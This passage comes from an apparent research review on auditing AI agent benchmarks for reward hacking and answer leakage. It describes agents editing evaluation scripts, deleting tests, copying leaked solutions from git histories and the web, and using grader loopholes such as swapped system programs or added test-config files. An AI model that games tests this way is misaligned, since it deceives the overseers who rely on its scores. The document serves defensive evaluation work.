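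I̶t̶ would be convenient if the class of fault predicted whether a repair will hold, but it does not.

SWE-bench Pro is also listed under isolation failure, and its repairs held. The conclusion that benchmarks "without fatal design flaws" can be repaired is also somewhat circular, since Wang and colleagues chose the four benchmarks for the longer experiment because their first patches had held. "None exploitable" means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and a different attacker might find some.

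Houlamy and colleagues saw the patching results as a case for redesigning the benchmark and built SplitBench. In one task, the agent must extend a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" returns "ace". In the original benchmark, the same test program runs the agent's code and checks for "ace", so code that takes over the test program can report a pass. In SplitBench, a small program in a throwaway environment runs the agent's code and sends back the value it produces, and an oracle outside that environment compares the value with "ace". Forging a message that the test passed doesn't work because the oracle checks the value itself.

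They converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, another software benchmark, at a median cost of about $10 a task. Most of the rest did not fit the design, for example because the task required a running service or a certain speed. The old and new graders gave the same result in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons, so the conversion did not noticeably change what the tasks measure. The separation is incomplete because in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the oracle still relies on the original test runner's report of whether existing features continue to work.

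When Houlamy and colleagues set a model to attack the converted tasks, 64 of its 307 completed attempts passed without solving the task. None did so through a fault in the separation, although the instructions barred the model from trying to escape its container. In 47 cases the model exploited tests that had been too weak from the start, and in 12 it relied only on answers that were already public. Two others resulted from mistakes in the conversion. In one of these, a comment in the oracle's code stated the expected answer, and the AI reviewer that checked the conversion had let it through.

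### Auditing the prompt

Answers can also appear in the agent's instructions, where an auditor may be less likely to look than in a comment. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, found them in the instructions of their own evaluation. They had built it while choosing models for a service at the chip maker Infineon, in which an agent looks up values such as supply voltage in the datasheets of electronic components. In the test, the agent had to find 25 such values.

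A late review of the code revealed two leaks. The program that assembled the prompt copied in the entire record for each question, including the correct value, the page and sentence it came from, the text the answer had to contain and the error tolerance. The record also had a description field, meant to explain which value the agent should look for. The descriptions paraphrased the answers, and most gave away the number.

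Restricting access to files or networks would not have helped, because the evaluator itself put the answer in the prompt. The repaired program copies only fields on a permitted list into the prompt, and every prompt has to pass through that one piece of code. This is safer than a list of forbidden fields, because a field added to the record later stays hidden unless somebody decides to show it. But a permitted field can itself contain the answer, as the description did. Ye and Lin therefore rewrote the descriptions, changed a question whose stated operating condition happened to equal its answer, and added 12 automatic tests to stop the leaks from coming back.

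Ye and Lin then reran everything with the repaired prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each found all 25 values in every repeat, so these two models evidently did not need the leak. The reruns don't fully clear the evaluation, because Ye and Lin chose the questions, the required text and the minimum confidence levels while the prompt was leaking. If they set a threshold because leaky runs passed it, that threshold remains suspect no matter how many times they rerun the models.

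To check this, a second person independently worked out the required text from the datasheets and agreed with the original on 21 of the 25 questions. An attempt to check the confidence levels the same way failed because the instructions were ambiguous. An early version of the guide that Ye and Lin wrote for this person also contained four of the answers, and after they fixed it, a formatting example still contained one. Anyone who writes instructions with the answer key open can easily make this mistake, which is a good reason to have someone else search the final prompt for every reference answer.

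### Auto Benchmark Audit

The faults described so far let an agent score without doing the work. Other faults make an honest agent fail, and an auditor reading the task files will find both kinds. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than BenchJack's, introduces Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), a tool that looks for both kinds one task at a time.

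ABA first has an agent download the benchmark's code and data, and its paper if available, and record where to find each task's instructions, environment, tests and reference solution. A second agent searches this material for faults in the instructions, the environment or the evaluation. For each fault, it must name the files that support the claim, explain why the fault matters and suggest a correction. To rate severity, it considers whether most of five experienced developers, given only the prompt, would reliably produce a solution that the tests accept. The rating is zero if the task is merely hard, and two, the maximum, if no amount of expertise could make up for what the prompt omits or the tests get wrong.

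The static audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found at least one major fault in 25.7% of them and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Mathematics had the lowest rate of major faults (13.2%), and safety and alignment had the highest (42.2%).

Many of the faults behind the 25.7% figure are ambiguous instructions, missing software or wrong reference answers, so it should not be read as a rate of contamination. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which suggests that the faults had mostly been lowering scores, whereas contamination normally raises them. A clear, fair and correctly specified task can also have a grader that is easy to fool. ABA's static audit found major faults in only 5 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks and 85 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro, yet BenchJack got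 near-perfect scores on both benchmarks without doing the work.

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in these benchmarks, so Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked ABA against several partial ones.

- **Maintainers' repairs.** The people who run Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed corrections that covered 21 separate issues. ABA, reading records of agent runs as well as the task files, found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches.
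- **Known faults in scientific benchmarks.** It found 15 of 24 issues in BixBench and 10 of 12 in ScienceAgentBench.
- **Human review.** Reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings from the static audit, and at least partly agreed with 91%.

ABA misses perhaps a third of the faults that experts already know about, and around a quarter of its major findings need correction or rejection. The share that needs neither is 73% in a sample of 56 findings, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 61% to 85%. Those findings also came from 12 prominent benchmarks and may not be typical of findings from the other 156. ABA is accurate enough for deciding which tasks a person should read first, but not for deleting tasks automatically.

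### Before the run or after it

Wang and colleagues prefer auditing a benchmark before use to monitoring agents afterwards. They object that monitoring comes late, relies on unreliable detectors, and adds a cost to every run.

Zheng and colleagues' static audit of Terminal-Bench 3 cost about $2 per task, while their full audit cost $5–10 per run. At those prices, one static audit of a 100-task benchmark would cost about $200, while full audits of five attempts at every task would cost $2,500–5,000 for each model.

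Mapping the agent's access before the run matters a great deal when the benchmark supplies rewards for training, because the model may have learned a shortcut by the time a monitor detects it. The timing matters less if the only purpose is to publish a score, since an evaluator who detects the shortcut before publication can still discard the result.

The evidence on reliability is more mixed. Zheng and colleagues tested 144 runs on tasks where reading the package could not settle whether the agent had used a shortcut. A detector that saw only the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. Their own system, which also had records of what entered the grader and where the score came from, gave a verdict on 126 of the runs and was right on 96% of those. Wang and colleagues are right to distrust monitors that read only transcripts, but a monitor can be given these other records too.

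A static audit also cannot show whether a run was honest. In one task that Zheng and colleagues studied, an agent had to group customer records that belonged to the same company or person. In one run, the agent worked out the groups from the records supplied. In another, it downloaded the hidden labels and copied them. Both runs had identical task files and received full marks.

ABA provides a rough measure of what static audits miss. When it read records of real runs alongside the task files, it flagged more major faults than the static audit did. On average, the static audit had rated only 53% of the tasks with these major faults as major. The extra faults included contamination during the run and environments that had changed since the benchmark's release. But leaks in test suites showed up mainly in the static audit, so reading runs can't replace reading files. Careful human review before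 release can also miss flaws. According to *every benchmark is broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each Terminal-Bench 2 task, and an adversarial agent tried to cheat on every one. The benchmark's developers still acknowledged that flaws might remain.

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, goes further and argues that no amount of patching would be enough. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a model in training whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not change. The agent had found reference solutions in the projects' git histories, and this immediate cause was easy to fix.

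After the repair, transcripts showed agents looking for the same projects on GitHub. Poolside tried blocking the site, which worked fairly well for the SWE-bench family. But other parts of the set-up needed GitHub to install software, and agents had legitimate reasons to read code there. Some agents then tried web archives, package registries and other hosting sites, not always successfully. Adams and colleagues conclude that benchmark design alone cannot solve the problem, because an agent with network access will always have some leaked solution to find.

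The objection seems right for tasks taken from public projects when the agent has internet access, though "always" is too strong. An evaluator can write new tasks and keep the solutions private, or run the agent offline, as CAISI does for its coding evaluations. But the objection does identify a gap in the reachability map. An auditor can list every file in a container but not every copy of a solution on the web, and a rule that allows access to a website for its manual also allows access to any solution posted there. Houlamy and colleagues accept the same limit, and SplitBench does not try to prevent agents from finding published solutions. Some tasks also can't be run offline. One in Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires the agent to download a video from YouTube.

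Poolside's alternatives also have gaps. An instruction not to copy solutions reduced copying in a model that was especially prone to it, but did not eliminate it. The instruction does mean that an agent that copies has broken a stated rule. Judging models were good at flagging shortcuts that Poolside had described to them, but they don't help with kinds that nobody has seen yet, so people and AI reviewers still read samples of runs. Even these reviewers can't settle every case. In a Terminal-Bench task about reproducing a computer-generated image, an agent found a small, well-known rendering program on its author's website and used it as inspiration without copying it. Adams and colleagues did not think they could dismiss this as cheating, since much of programming involves relating new problems to solved ones.

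## Pilot runs and what they leave behind

A map of files and permissions describes how an evaluation set-up should behave, but evaluators have to run it to learn how it actually behaves. They begin with submissions whose correct score they already know. These pilot runs can leave behind answers that are still there when the scored runs start, so the evaluators have to clean up first.

### Trial runs with known results

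The simplest trial uses a null agent, a dummy that does nothing.

| Trial run | Result needed | What another result means | What the needed result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | Zero | The oracle rewards no work, or treats a crash as a pass | Less trivial ways past the oracle |
| Reference solution | Full marks, every time | The task, the environment, the oracle or the solution itself is faulty | Whether other correct solutions pass |
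| Plausible wrong solution | Fail | The tests are too weak | Other wrong solutions |
| Agent told to look for shortcuts | It finds none | Somebody has to close the shortcut | Shortcuts that this agent missed |
| Deliberately planted leak | The monitoring reports it | A real leak of this kind would go unnoticed | Leaks of other kinds |

τ-bench, which counted empty responses as successes, would have failed on the first line.

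In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined the records of pilot runs from the making of Terminal-Bench 3. The records cover 1,309 runs of an empty solution, 1,605 runs of reference solutions and 4,668 trials in which the prompt told an agent to pass by any available route. No agent had honestly solved 125 of the 639 tasks, but only 78 of those might really be hard. The other 47 were ruled out for four reasons: the reference solution failed on 14, infrastructure faults caused at least half of the failures on 8, 4 could be passed only by bypassing the tests, and the records did not establish that a working solution existed for 21.

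Broken tasks matter to a contamination audit because if honest work cannot pass, every pass comes from a shortcut. But one successful run of the reference solution isn't strong evidence that a task works, and 53 of the 78 tasks had only one. Terminal-Bench (2025) describes a task from the benchmark's first version that required downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) admits a task only if its reference solution runs reproducibly and gets full marks on every hidden case.

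A good wrong solution should be one that a hurried grader might accept. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the oracle checks only the waypoints, an agent could get credit for a driving route.

Searching for shortcuts requires many attempts. If an agent finds a shortcut with probability *q* on each independent attempt, the probability that it finds none in *n* attempts is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured a different kind of misconduct, unauthorised changes to simulated company databases, but the same arithmetic applies. Claude Opus 4.6 made such changes in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a single run would look clean 84% of the time, and it would take 18 runs to reduce the chance of missing the misconduct to below 5%. The searching agent should also be at least as capable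 as the agents that will be tested.

Planted leaks test the monitoring, but they can be too easy to catch. Ye and Lin built a detector for agents that give the right value without properly consulting the datasheet. They created 50 such runs by withholding the tools for navigating the datasheet or for cross-checking a value. The detector caught all 50 and raised no alarm on 207 ordinary correct runs. But its rules check whether the agent called those same tools, so it was almost certain to catch these runs, as Ye and Lin acknowledge. An agent that calls every expected tool on the wrong document would satisfy the rules. It would be better if someone who had not seen the detection rules planted the leaks. Even then, a detector that caught 20 out of 20 could still miss up to 14% of similar leaks (at 95% confidence).

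### An oracle that changes what it grades

All of these trials depend on the oracle's verdict, so the oracle has to be stable before the other results mean anything. Suppose the lender's evaluation script saves each set of predictions and reuses the saved file if it finds one. If the lender scores the reference classifier first and the null agent second, the null agent will get the reference classifier's score. In the opposite order, the reference classifier will get the null agent's score and appear to have failed. Neither result is evidence about the tests, and the lender could waste days fixing the wrong part.

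In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Junjie Chen found a fault of this kind in τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers and changes a database on their behalf. To work out what the database should contain, the oracle resets it and runs the reference solution. It then compares the result with what the agent left, but never restores the agent's version. The first verdict is unaffected, but if the oracle checks again, it finds the reference solution's database and passes the agent, even if the agent did nothing except say goodbye.

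τ-bench's own program uses the first verdict. Chen's program scored each run separately after the session had ended, which made it the second reader. Chen repaired the scores of 4,320 runs by repeating the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. Success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and no run changed from a fail to a pass. The error also distorted the comparison between agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 33.6 points and fell from first place to third, while Qwen3.7-Plus lost 24.5 and rose from second to first, although its lead over the new runner-up was too small to be reliable.

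The same oracle adds the reference actions to the record of what the agent did, so an auditor who reads only that record might conclude that an honest agent copied the answer. Chen cites a user's report that found these additions in 1,523 of 2,334 airline runs in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's public τ-bench records. In 58 records, the complete reference solution appeared although the agent had not called any tool.

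Chen proposes eight checks. The first five are invariants, which must hold whatever the task, and the other three are controls with known answers.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| INV-1 | Scoring does not change the state that the oracle grades |
| INV-2 | Scoring twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state |
| INV-3 | The order in which the oracle scores runs does not affect the verdicts |
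| INV-4 | If the oracle crashes partway, it restores the state and reports the error |
| INV-5 | After the session, the state and the list of actions are still as the agent left them |
| CTL-1 | An agent that achieves nothing fails, even if it says the required words |
| CTL-2 | The reference solution passes |
| CTL-3 | A correct answer in an accepted alternative spelling passes |

To see whether these checks would expose a bad oracle, Chen broke one deliberately in seven ways. The defective oracles

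- changed the state and never restored it;
- restored it only when nothing crashed;
- restored the data but not the list of actions;
- gave verdicts that depended on scoring order;
- passed everything;
- ignored the database; or
- rejected correct answers over small differences in format.

Chen wrote 21 variants of these defects and tried each on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and an artificial set of tasks. In 57 of the 63 combinations, a separate test could distinguish the broken oracle from the original. The checks caught 54 of those 57 and did not flag the original oracle.

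All three misses involved an oracle that suppresses the error when it crashes. INV-4 can only detect a crash if the error is visible, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. The checks also did not detect a fault outside the seven classes, in which an oracle accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one, such as 70 inside 170. Chen designed both the defects and the checks, so 54 out of 57 is not an estimate of how many unknown defects the checks would find.

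The results are still useful for choosing checks. Scoring each run twice and comparing only the verdicts caught none of the 57, so an auditor must also compare the state. A basic set of checks missed 20 combinations that the full set caught, and the full set took less than twice as long. Chen could not apply the method to a second benchmark because an outside program could not reconstruct the correct final state from that benchmark's records.

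### Weak tests that survive review

Terminal-Bench 2.0 still had weak tests after its long review by people and an adversarial agent. In a later outside audit, Claude Opus 4.5 read each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and rated the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. It gave 15 of the 89 tasks a 3 or lower. The person who ran the audit judged two of these to be false alarms and lacked the expertise to assess three others, which leaves ten with real weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 did not exist when the benchmark's developers did their own review.

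One of the weak tasks asks the agent to recover lost changes from a project's history and merge them. The finished files were already in a folder the agent could read, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so the agent could have passed by copying them. In another task, the reference solution violates the instructions by accepting certain invalid internet addresses, but it passes because the tests include no such address. A successful reference run therefore doesn't show that the reference solution is correct.

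Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1. *Benchmarks as Software* compares 19 agents on the two versions and reports that scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). As in ABA's audit, most of the faults had apparently been preventing agents from solving tasks honestly. The opposite fault, where an agent can pass without doing the work, is also common. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on more than a year of writing and reviewing Terminal-Bench tasks, and cites evidence that over 15% of tasks in popular benchmarks of this type are open to reward hacking.

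Evaluators can search for weak tests by generating many wrong solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect patches (code changes) and ran each project's own tests on them. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests accepted at least one such patch for 14 of 49 tasks. The model succeeded on nine of these tasks in the first round and on the other five after seeing why its earlier patches had failed. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the tests accepted wrong patches for 4 of 16 tasks after a single attempt at each. The SWE-bench search cost only about $6 in model fees. Rajan counted a patch as successful if it passed the tests, so evaluators who use this method should also confirm that the patch is wrong.

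Rajan then found that 134 published submissions scored about 14 percentage points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for difficulty as rated by human developers. This may mean that real agents benefit from weak tests. The stated margin of error (11.8 to 16.5 points) is too narrow, though, because all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 weak tasks are easier in a way that the human ratings missed, adding more submissions will not reveal it.

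Tests added to reject wrong patches can themselves be wrong. When a model wrote such tests for 11 tasks, a second model read them and judged 10 of the tasks repaired. Rajan then ran the new tests on the reference solutions, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed. One test expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them. Adding tests like these would have made honest agents fail. Rajan then discarded any test that the reference solution failed and asked for another. This repaired 9 of the 11 tasks, though the second model still judged whether the tests would stop the wrong patches. Running each new test on the wrong patch would check this directly.

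### How the pilot contaminates the scored runs

A pilot usually runs on the same machines as the scored runs and often uses the same agent. In the loan example, the lender might leave the reference classifier in the workspace, where the agent could simply submit it. The pilot could also leave behind saved predictions, an experiment log listing what worked, or the planted leak. If the pilot agent had internet access, it may also have left traces on the web.

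Building a new workspace for each run is safer than deleting what pilot runs leave behind, because whoever deletes it might forget something. Khurdi creates a fresh database for every run and saves a copy of its starting contents, so that any unintended change between runs will show. Before the scored runs, Khurdi also performed the same actions in five copies of the database and found that only the timestamps differed.

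A new workspace does not clear an agent's memory if the scaffold stores notes elsewhere, such as in an account with the scaffold's developer. An agent that noted during the pilot where the outcomes were stored could look up the note in a scored run, so the evaluator should erase the notes or use a new account. If long-term memory is part of the product under test, every run can start from the same saved memory, as long as that memory came from other tasks.

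People also carry information from the pilot into the scored runs. Suppose 10 of 100 test tasks served as pilot tasks, and the evaluators adjusted the prompt until the agent's success on those 10 rose from 50% to 90%. Even if the new prompt is no better on the other 90, the overall score rises by four points. Using separate pilot tasks solves this problem. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes splitting Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 tasks for development and 53 for the final test, with similar proportions of easy and hard tasks in each. The smaller test gives a less precise score. For an agent that solves half the tasks, the standard error rises from about 5.3 percentage points with all 89 tasks to 6.9 with 53.

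Every task needs to be tested before it is used. Scripted trials with a null agent or a reference solution can safely run on all of the tasks, because neither changes in response to the test items. The search for shortcuts also needs the real tasks, but a model outside the scored comparison can do it. Any pilot needs separate items if its scores will influence the prompt, the scaffold or a threshold.

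Pilot results can also influence the answer key. Ye and Lin corrected three reference answers after models gave different ones, and in each case the datasheet supported the model's answer. However, this method would have missed any error in the key that the models also made.

Ye and Lin set their confidence thresholds while their prompt was leaking answers, but the thresholds probably did little harm. In their archive, the agents' stated confidence exceeded the threshold by a median of 0.27, and the threshold decided only one of 74 results.

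### Rules frozen and dated before the scored runs

An auditor needs to know the date of a choice to judge whether a leak or a pilot result could have influenced it. Ye and Lin dated their choices from their project's version history. They fixed the prompt leak on 18 May 2026, six days after they had finished setting the questions, the required text and the confidence thresholds. They wrote the detector's rules on 22 May, so the leak could not have influenced those.

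Khurdi's protocol made such decisions in advance. Khurdi developed the evaluation with four models and held out three others. Before running any of the three, Khurdi froze a version of the tasks, the testing software, the program that labels damage and the statistical methods. If the testing software was repaired after that, any model that had already run would no longer count as held out. Each of the 20 tasks came with a script proving that it was solvable and other scripts that had to fail in specified ways. Success required a valid action, so a model could not pass by doing nothing.

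The protocol also stated which results would count against each claim. Khurdi had hoped to show that agents in general make forbidden changes while saying they have refused. But the held-out models mostly made the changes openly, so Khurdi demoted the claim, as the protocol required.

The protocol called for a rerun of any combination of model and task in which more than 20% of runs ended in errors, but Khurdi kept two held-out combinations with error rates of 56% and 38%, and disclosed this. Another rule required a "pooled" rate above 0.5 without specifying how to pool. If each combination counts equally, the rate is 0.575 and passes, but if each is weighted by its number of damaging runs, the rate is 0.494 and fails. Running the full analysis on invented data before the freeze would probably have exposed the ambiguity in time to fix it.

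Pilot results sometimes justify changing the plan. Chen dropped one agent from a second experiment because the behaviour under study had not appeared in any of its 120 pilot runs. Chen was following a stopping rule written beforehand, but still reported the change as a departure from the original design.

### Go or no-go for the loan-default classifier

The lender has now moved the test file and the evaluation script out of the agent's reach. It has also built a reference solution, a classifier that scores 75% on the test loans, five points more than the starting classifier. One "no" in the table stops the scored runs, and after fixing the problem the lender goes through the whole list again.

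| Check | Go only if |
|---|---|
| Stable oracle | Scoring the starting classifier, the reference classifier and the starting classifier again gives 70%, 75% and 70%, and leaves the test data unchanged |
| Null agent | Leaving the starting classifier alone gives a gain of exactly zero, and an empty or crashed submission earns nothing |
| Reference solution | The gain is five points in each of five fresh workspaces |
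| Plausible wrong solution | A classifier that relies on debt-collection fees, which the lender records only after a default, shows no gain |
| Search for shortcuts | A model at least as capable as the scored agents makes 20 attempts and finds no way to raise the score without improving the classifier |
| Planted leaks | The monitoring reports a script that opens a decoy file of outcomes, and also a training script that reads the file indirectly |
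| Clean start | Every scored run gets a new workspace without the decoy, the reference classifier or old logs, and the agent's memory is empty |
| Separate pilot items | The lender adjusted prompts and thresholds only on loans to borrowers who do not appear in the test file |
| Frozen rules | A dated record fixes the software versions, prompts, time limits, number of attempts, method of combining them, and grounds for rejecting a run |

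## Detecting an altered oracle

After freezing its evaluation script and test data, the lender still has to confirm that the same script and data produced the final score. Auditors check this by comparing hashes of the files, because rereading the code and 2,000 loan records after every run would be slow and could easily miss a small change.

### Hashes, manifests and clean copies

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a digest or hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to construct a second file that matches the digest of a given file, so an auditor can treat two files with the same digest as identical. Different digests prove that the files differ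 but not how, so the change could be a corrected spelling mistake in a comment or a rewritten accuracy formula.

A manifest lists files and the digest of each. The *EnvOS* manifest covers 29 paths in the project's repository, along with the container images, the task generator and the name of the requested model. If any of these has changed since the freeze, the program driving the evaluation rejects the run.

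For the lender, the audit has four steps.

1. Before the run, compute the digests of the evaluation script, the test loans, their outcomes and the libraries that the script imports. Store this manifest where the agent cannot write.
2. After the run, stop any processes the agent left behind, compute the digests again and compare them with the manifest.
3. Copy the finished classifier out of the workspace and score it with a clean copy of the oracle, which has been out of the agent's reach throughout.
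4. Compare this clean-copy score with the score reported from the workspace.

The program that computes the digests must also be out of the agent's reach. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a set-up in which several agents share administrator rights on one isolated computer. An agent could replace the tools that inspect files with versions that hide its changes. Hashing those tools would be circular, because the hash would come from tools on the same computer. Uploading a fresh checking program would not help either, because the agent controls the shell that runs it and could put clean files back during the check. A server outside the computer therefore fetches a list of the tools and graded inputs, with the time each file last changed, and compares it with a baseline taken at the start. The server checks again before blocking anything, and repeats the comparison after grading and before giving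 credit.

The clean copy is more useful to the lender than the manifest because it produces a score the lender can use. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When an agent finishes, the evaluation software creates a new workspace from a trusted copy and transfers only the submission, one named file and one named folder, into it. Nothing else the agent changed can affect the verdict, and the software ignores the agent's report of whether it succeeded.

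### When the two scores disagree

Suppose the lender had left the evaluation script in the workspace. The agent reports an accuracy of 0.94 on 2,000 test loans (1,880 correct predictions), but the clean copy of the script gives 0.81 (1,620 correct). The starting classifier scored 0.70, so the agent has reported a gain of 24 points, compared with 11 under the clean copy.

In one version of this example, the evaluation script's digest has changed. The lender compares the old and new scripts line by line and finds that the new one skips the 1,000 loans about which the classifier is least certain. The classifier was right about 940 of the other 1,000, an accuracy of 0.94, so the edit accounts for the whole gap. The lender can record tampering, with a dependence of 13 points. If the edited script had produced only 0.83, the lender would have to look for another cause as well.

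The clean-copy score of 0.81 excludes the effect of the edit, but it does not rule out exposure. If the agent trained its classifier on the test loans, the classifier will still score high against an unaltered oracle. Detecting that requires a log of the files the training script opened, or checks for copied data.

Suppose that every digest matches, but the scores are still 0.94 and 0.81. The lender can rerun the workspace's script on the finished classifier. If the result is 0.94, the script probably depends on something that has changed and is missing from the manifest, such as a library. If the result is 0.81, the reported figure did not come from this script and this classifier. The agent may have typed 0.94 into the results file, or edited the script and later restored it. It may also have made an honest mistake, such as reporting accuracy on the validation loans or the score of an earlier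 version. The transcript may show which of these happened. If not, the lender can use 0.81 and record the cause of the gap as unknown.

| | Scores agree | Scores differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Digests match** | No sign of an altered oracle | An unlisted file changed, the agent restored a file or wrote the result itself, or there was an honest fault |
| **A digest changed** | The edit had no effect on this score | Check whether the edit reproduces the gap |

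### RewardHackingAgents

Atinafu and Cohen used these comparisons in an experiment with three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative (SST-2). Each episode, or run, began with a new workspace. The agent proposed edits to the files, and the software applied them, trained the classifier and evaluated it.

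The detectors used three kinds of evidence: the digest of the evaluation script, a log of the files that the training code tried to open, and any difference between the reported score and a reference score. When a difference in scores was the only evidence of tampering, the software labelled it inconclusive.

Atinafu and Cohen tested three kinds of agent. A scripted attacker tried both to tamper with the evaluation and to read the test data. A benign control made no edits. Two "natural" agents were told to improve the score, in an ordinary instruction that did not suggest tampering or reading the test data. Everything was run with two language models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen1.5-7B, under four levels of protection. Each combination of model and protection had 120 scripted episodes, 120 benign ones and 240 natural ones, for a total of 3,840.

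The scripted attacker's results were the same for both models.

| Protection | What it does | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent can edit the evaluation, and training code can read test files | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator lock | A clean copy computes the score; the software records changes to the script | 0% | 100% |
| Training denial | The software refuses training code's requests for test files | 100% | 0% |
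| Full lock | Both of the above | 0% | 0% |

The evaluator lock ignores the agent's edits by scoring with a clean copy of the script, but that copy will still give a high score to a classifier that has learned the test answers. Training denial keeps those answers out of the classifier but doesn't stop an edited script from reporting a better score than the classifier earned. An evaluation therefore needs both defences. The uniform percentages come from repeating a fixed attack 120 times, so they give little evidence of how the defences would handle a different attack.

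The natural agents attempted to tamper in about half of their episodes. These attempts succeeded when the agents could edit the evaluation, and the reported scores then tended to be well above the true ones. None succeeded under the evaluator lock or the full lock. The logs contain no attempt by a natural agent to read test data during training.

The detectors produced no false positives in the 960 benign episodes. This is limited evidence of their accuracy, because the agent made no edits in those episodes and so could not have changed the script's digest. The result does not show whether the detectors can recognise an edit as harmless. A better control would be an agent that makes honest changes near the evaluation code, such as fixing a broken file path.

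With the natural agents, the evaluator lock and the full lock increased the median running time by about 25–31%. Training denial alone added a few per cent. In the benign episodes, the full lock added about 2%, and Atinafu and Cohen attribute this small increase to the absence of edits and repeated evaluations. The lender would probably accept a 31% increase for a final score, though it might prefer lighter checks during development.

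### How far the 50% figure can be trusted

The two language models are very small by current standards, so their behaviour may be weak evidence of how the agents that companies now deploy behave. The tampering rate also counts attempts regardless of intent, so a weak model that rewrites every file it sees would have a high rate. Many of the agents' edits did inflate their scores, but this doesn't show that the models meant to cheat.

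The rate also pools two natural agents with equal numbers of episodes. The pooled rate would be 50% if one agent edited the script every time and the other never did, or if each edited it half of the time. These two cases call for different conclusions, but Atinafu and Cohen give no breakdown by agent. In the first case, the rate would mostly reflect one agent's design, and running more episodes would not make it more general.

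The log shows no leakage attempts, but it could have missed some, because it covers file operations inside the main program and may not record files opened by a separate program that the training code starts. Atinafu and Cohen suggest monitoring at the operating-system level, which would cover both.

Stronger agents edited tests much less often. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents programming problems in a folder where they could edit the tests. On 145 clearly specified problems, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code never changed the tests. Google's Gemini CLI changed them before testing in one run (0.7%) and deleted them after passing in five (3.4%). Gabor and colleagues think the deletions probably came from training the model to clean up its own test files. Comparing digests at the end would have flagged all six runs, so an auditor also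 needs to know when each change happened.

The tasks and instructions were different, so the contrast with 50% doesn't show that better models are more honest. Gabor and colleagues also tested agents on nine problems whose tests rejected some correct answers. No agent edited a test, but Codex wrote the expected answers into its code four times. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with shortcuts, including tampering with functions relevant to the evaluation, and at least one model took none of them. A single tampering rate for AI agents in general would therefore mean very little.

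### What a matching manifest can miss

A manifest covers only the files it lists, but an agent can also affect the score by adding a new file. Wang and colleagues found this problem in SWE-bench. Before scoring, its grading system restores the test files named in the official test patch but doesn't remove other files the agent created. The test runner automatically loads certain configuration files, so a new one could change the reported results while every file in the manifest still had the right digest.

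A better manifest covers the whole directory, so that any unexpected file counts as a change. Better still, the evaluator can start from a clean environment and admit only the files the task requires. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks, applies the agent's changes in a fresh container and then restores all the test files. *Sandman* (2026), a service for training agents, does much the same but also excludes test-configuration files from the agent's changes, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

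A fresh container is not enough if the agent's changes bring the unwanted file with them. Houlamy and colleagues point out that DeepSWE tests the work in a separate environment but first applies the agent's patch there, including any files the agent added. SplitBench instead compares every file in the directories meant for the agent's work with the original, records each changed file and its digest in a manifest, and leaves everything else behind.

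This also deals with changed programs and libraries. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent could replace a system program that the test set-up later used, and gain control of the tests without editing them. Under SplitBench, the replacement stays behind because it is outside the permitted directories. While converting tasks to SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents write 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them. SplitBench accepted none, but a converted task had to reject its attacks before it could join the collection. The result for the original graders is more informative, although the agents designed the attacks to succeed and they may not resemble what an ordinary agent would do.

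If the oracle loads the agent's code into its own process, that code can alter the oracle in memory without changing any file on disk, so even a complete list of files would not cover such an alteration. The lender avoids this risk by running the classifier separately and passing only its predictions to the oracle.

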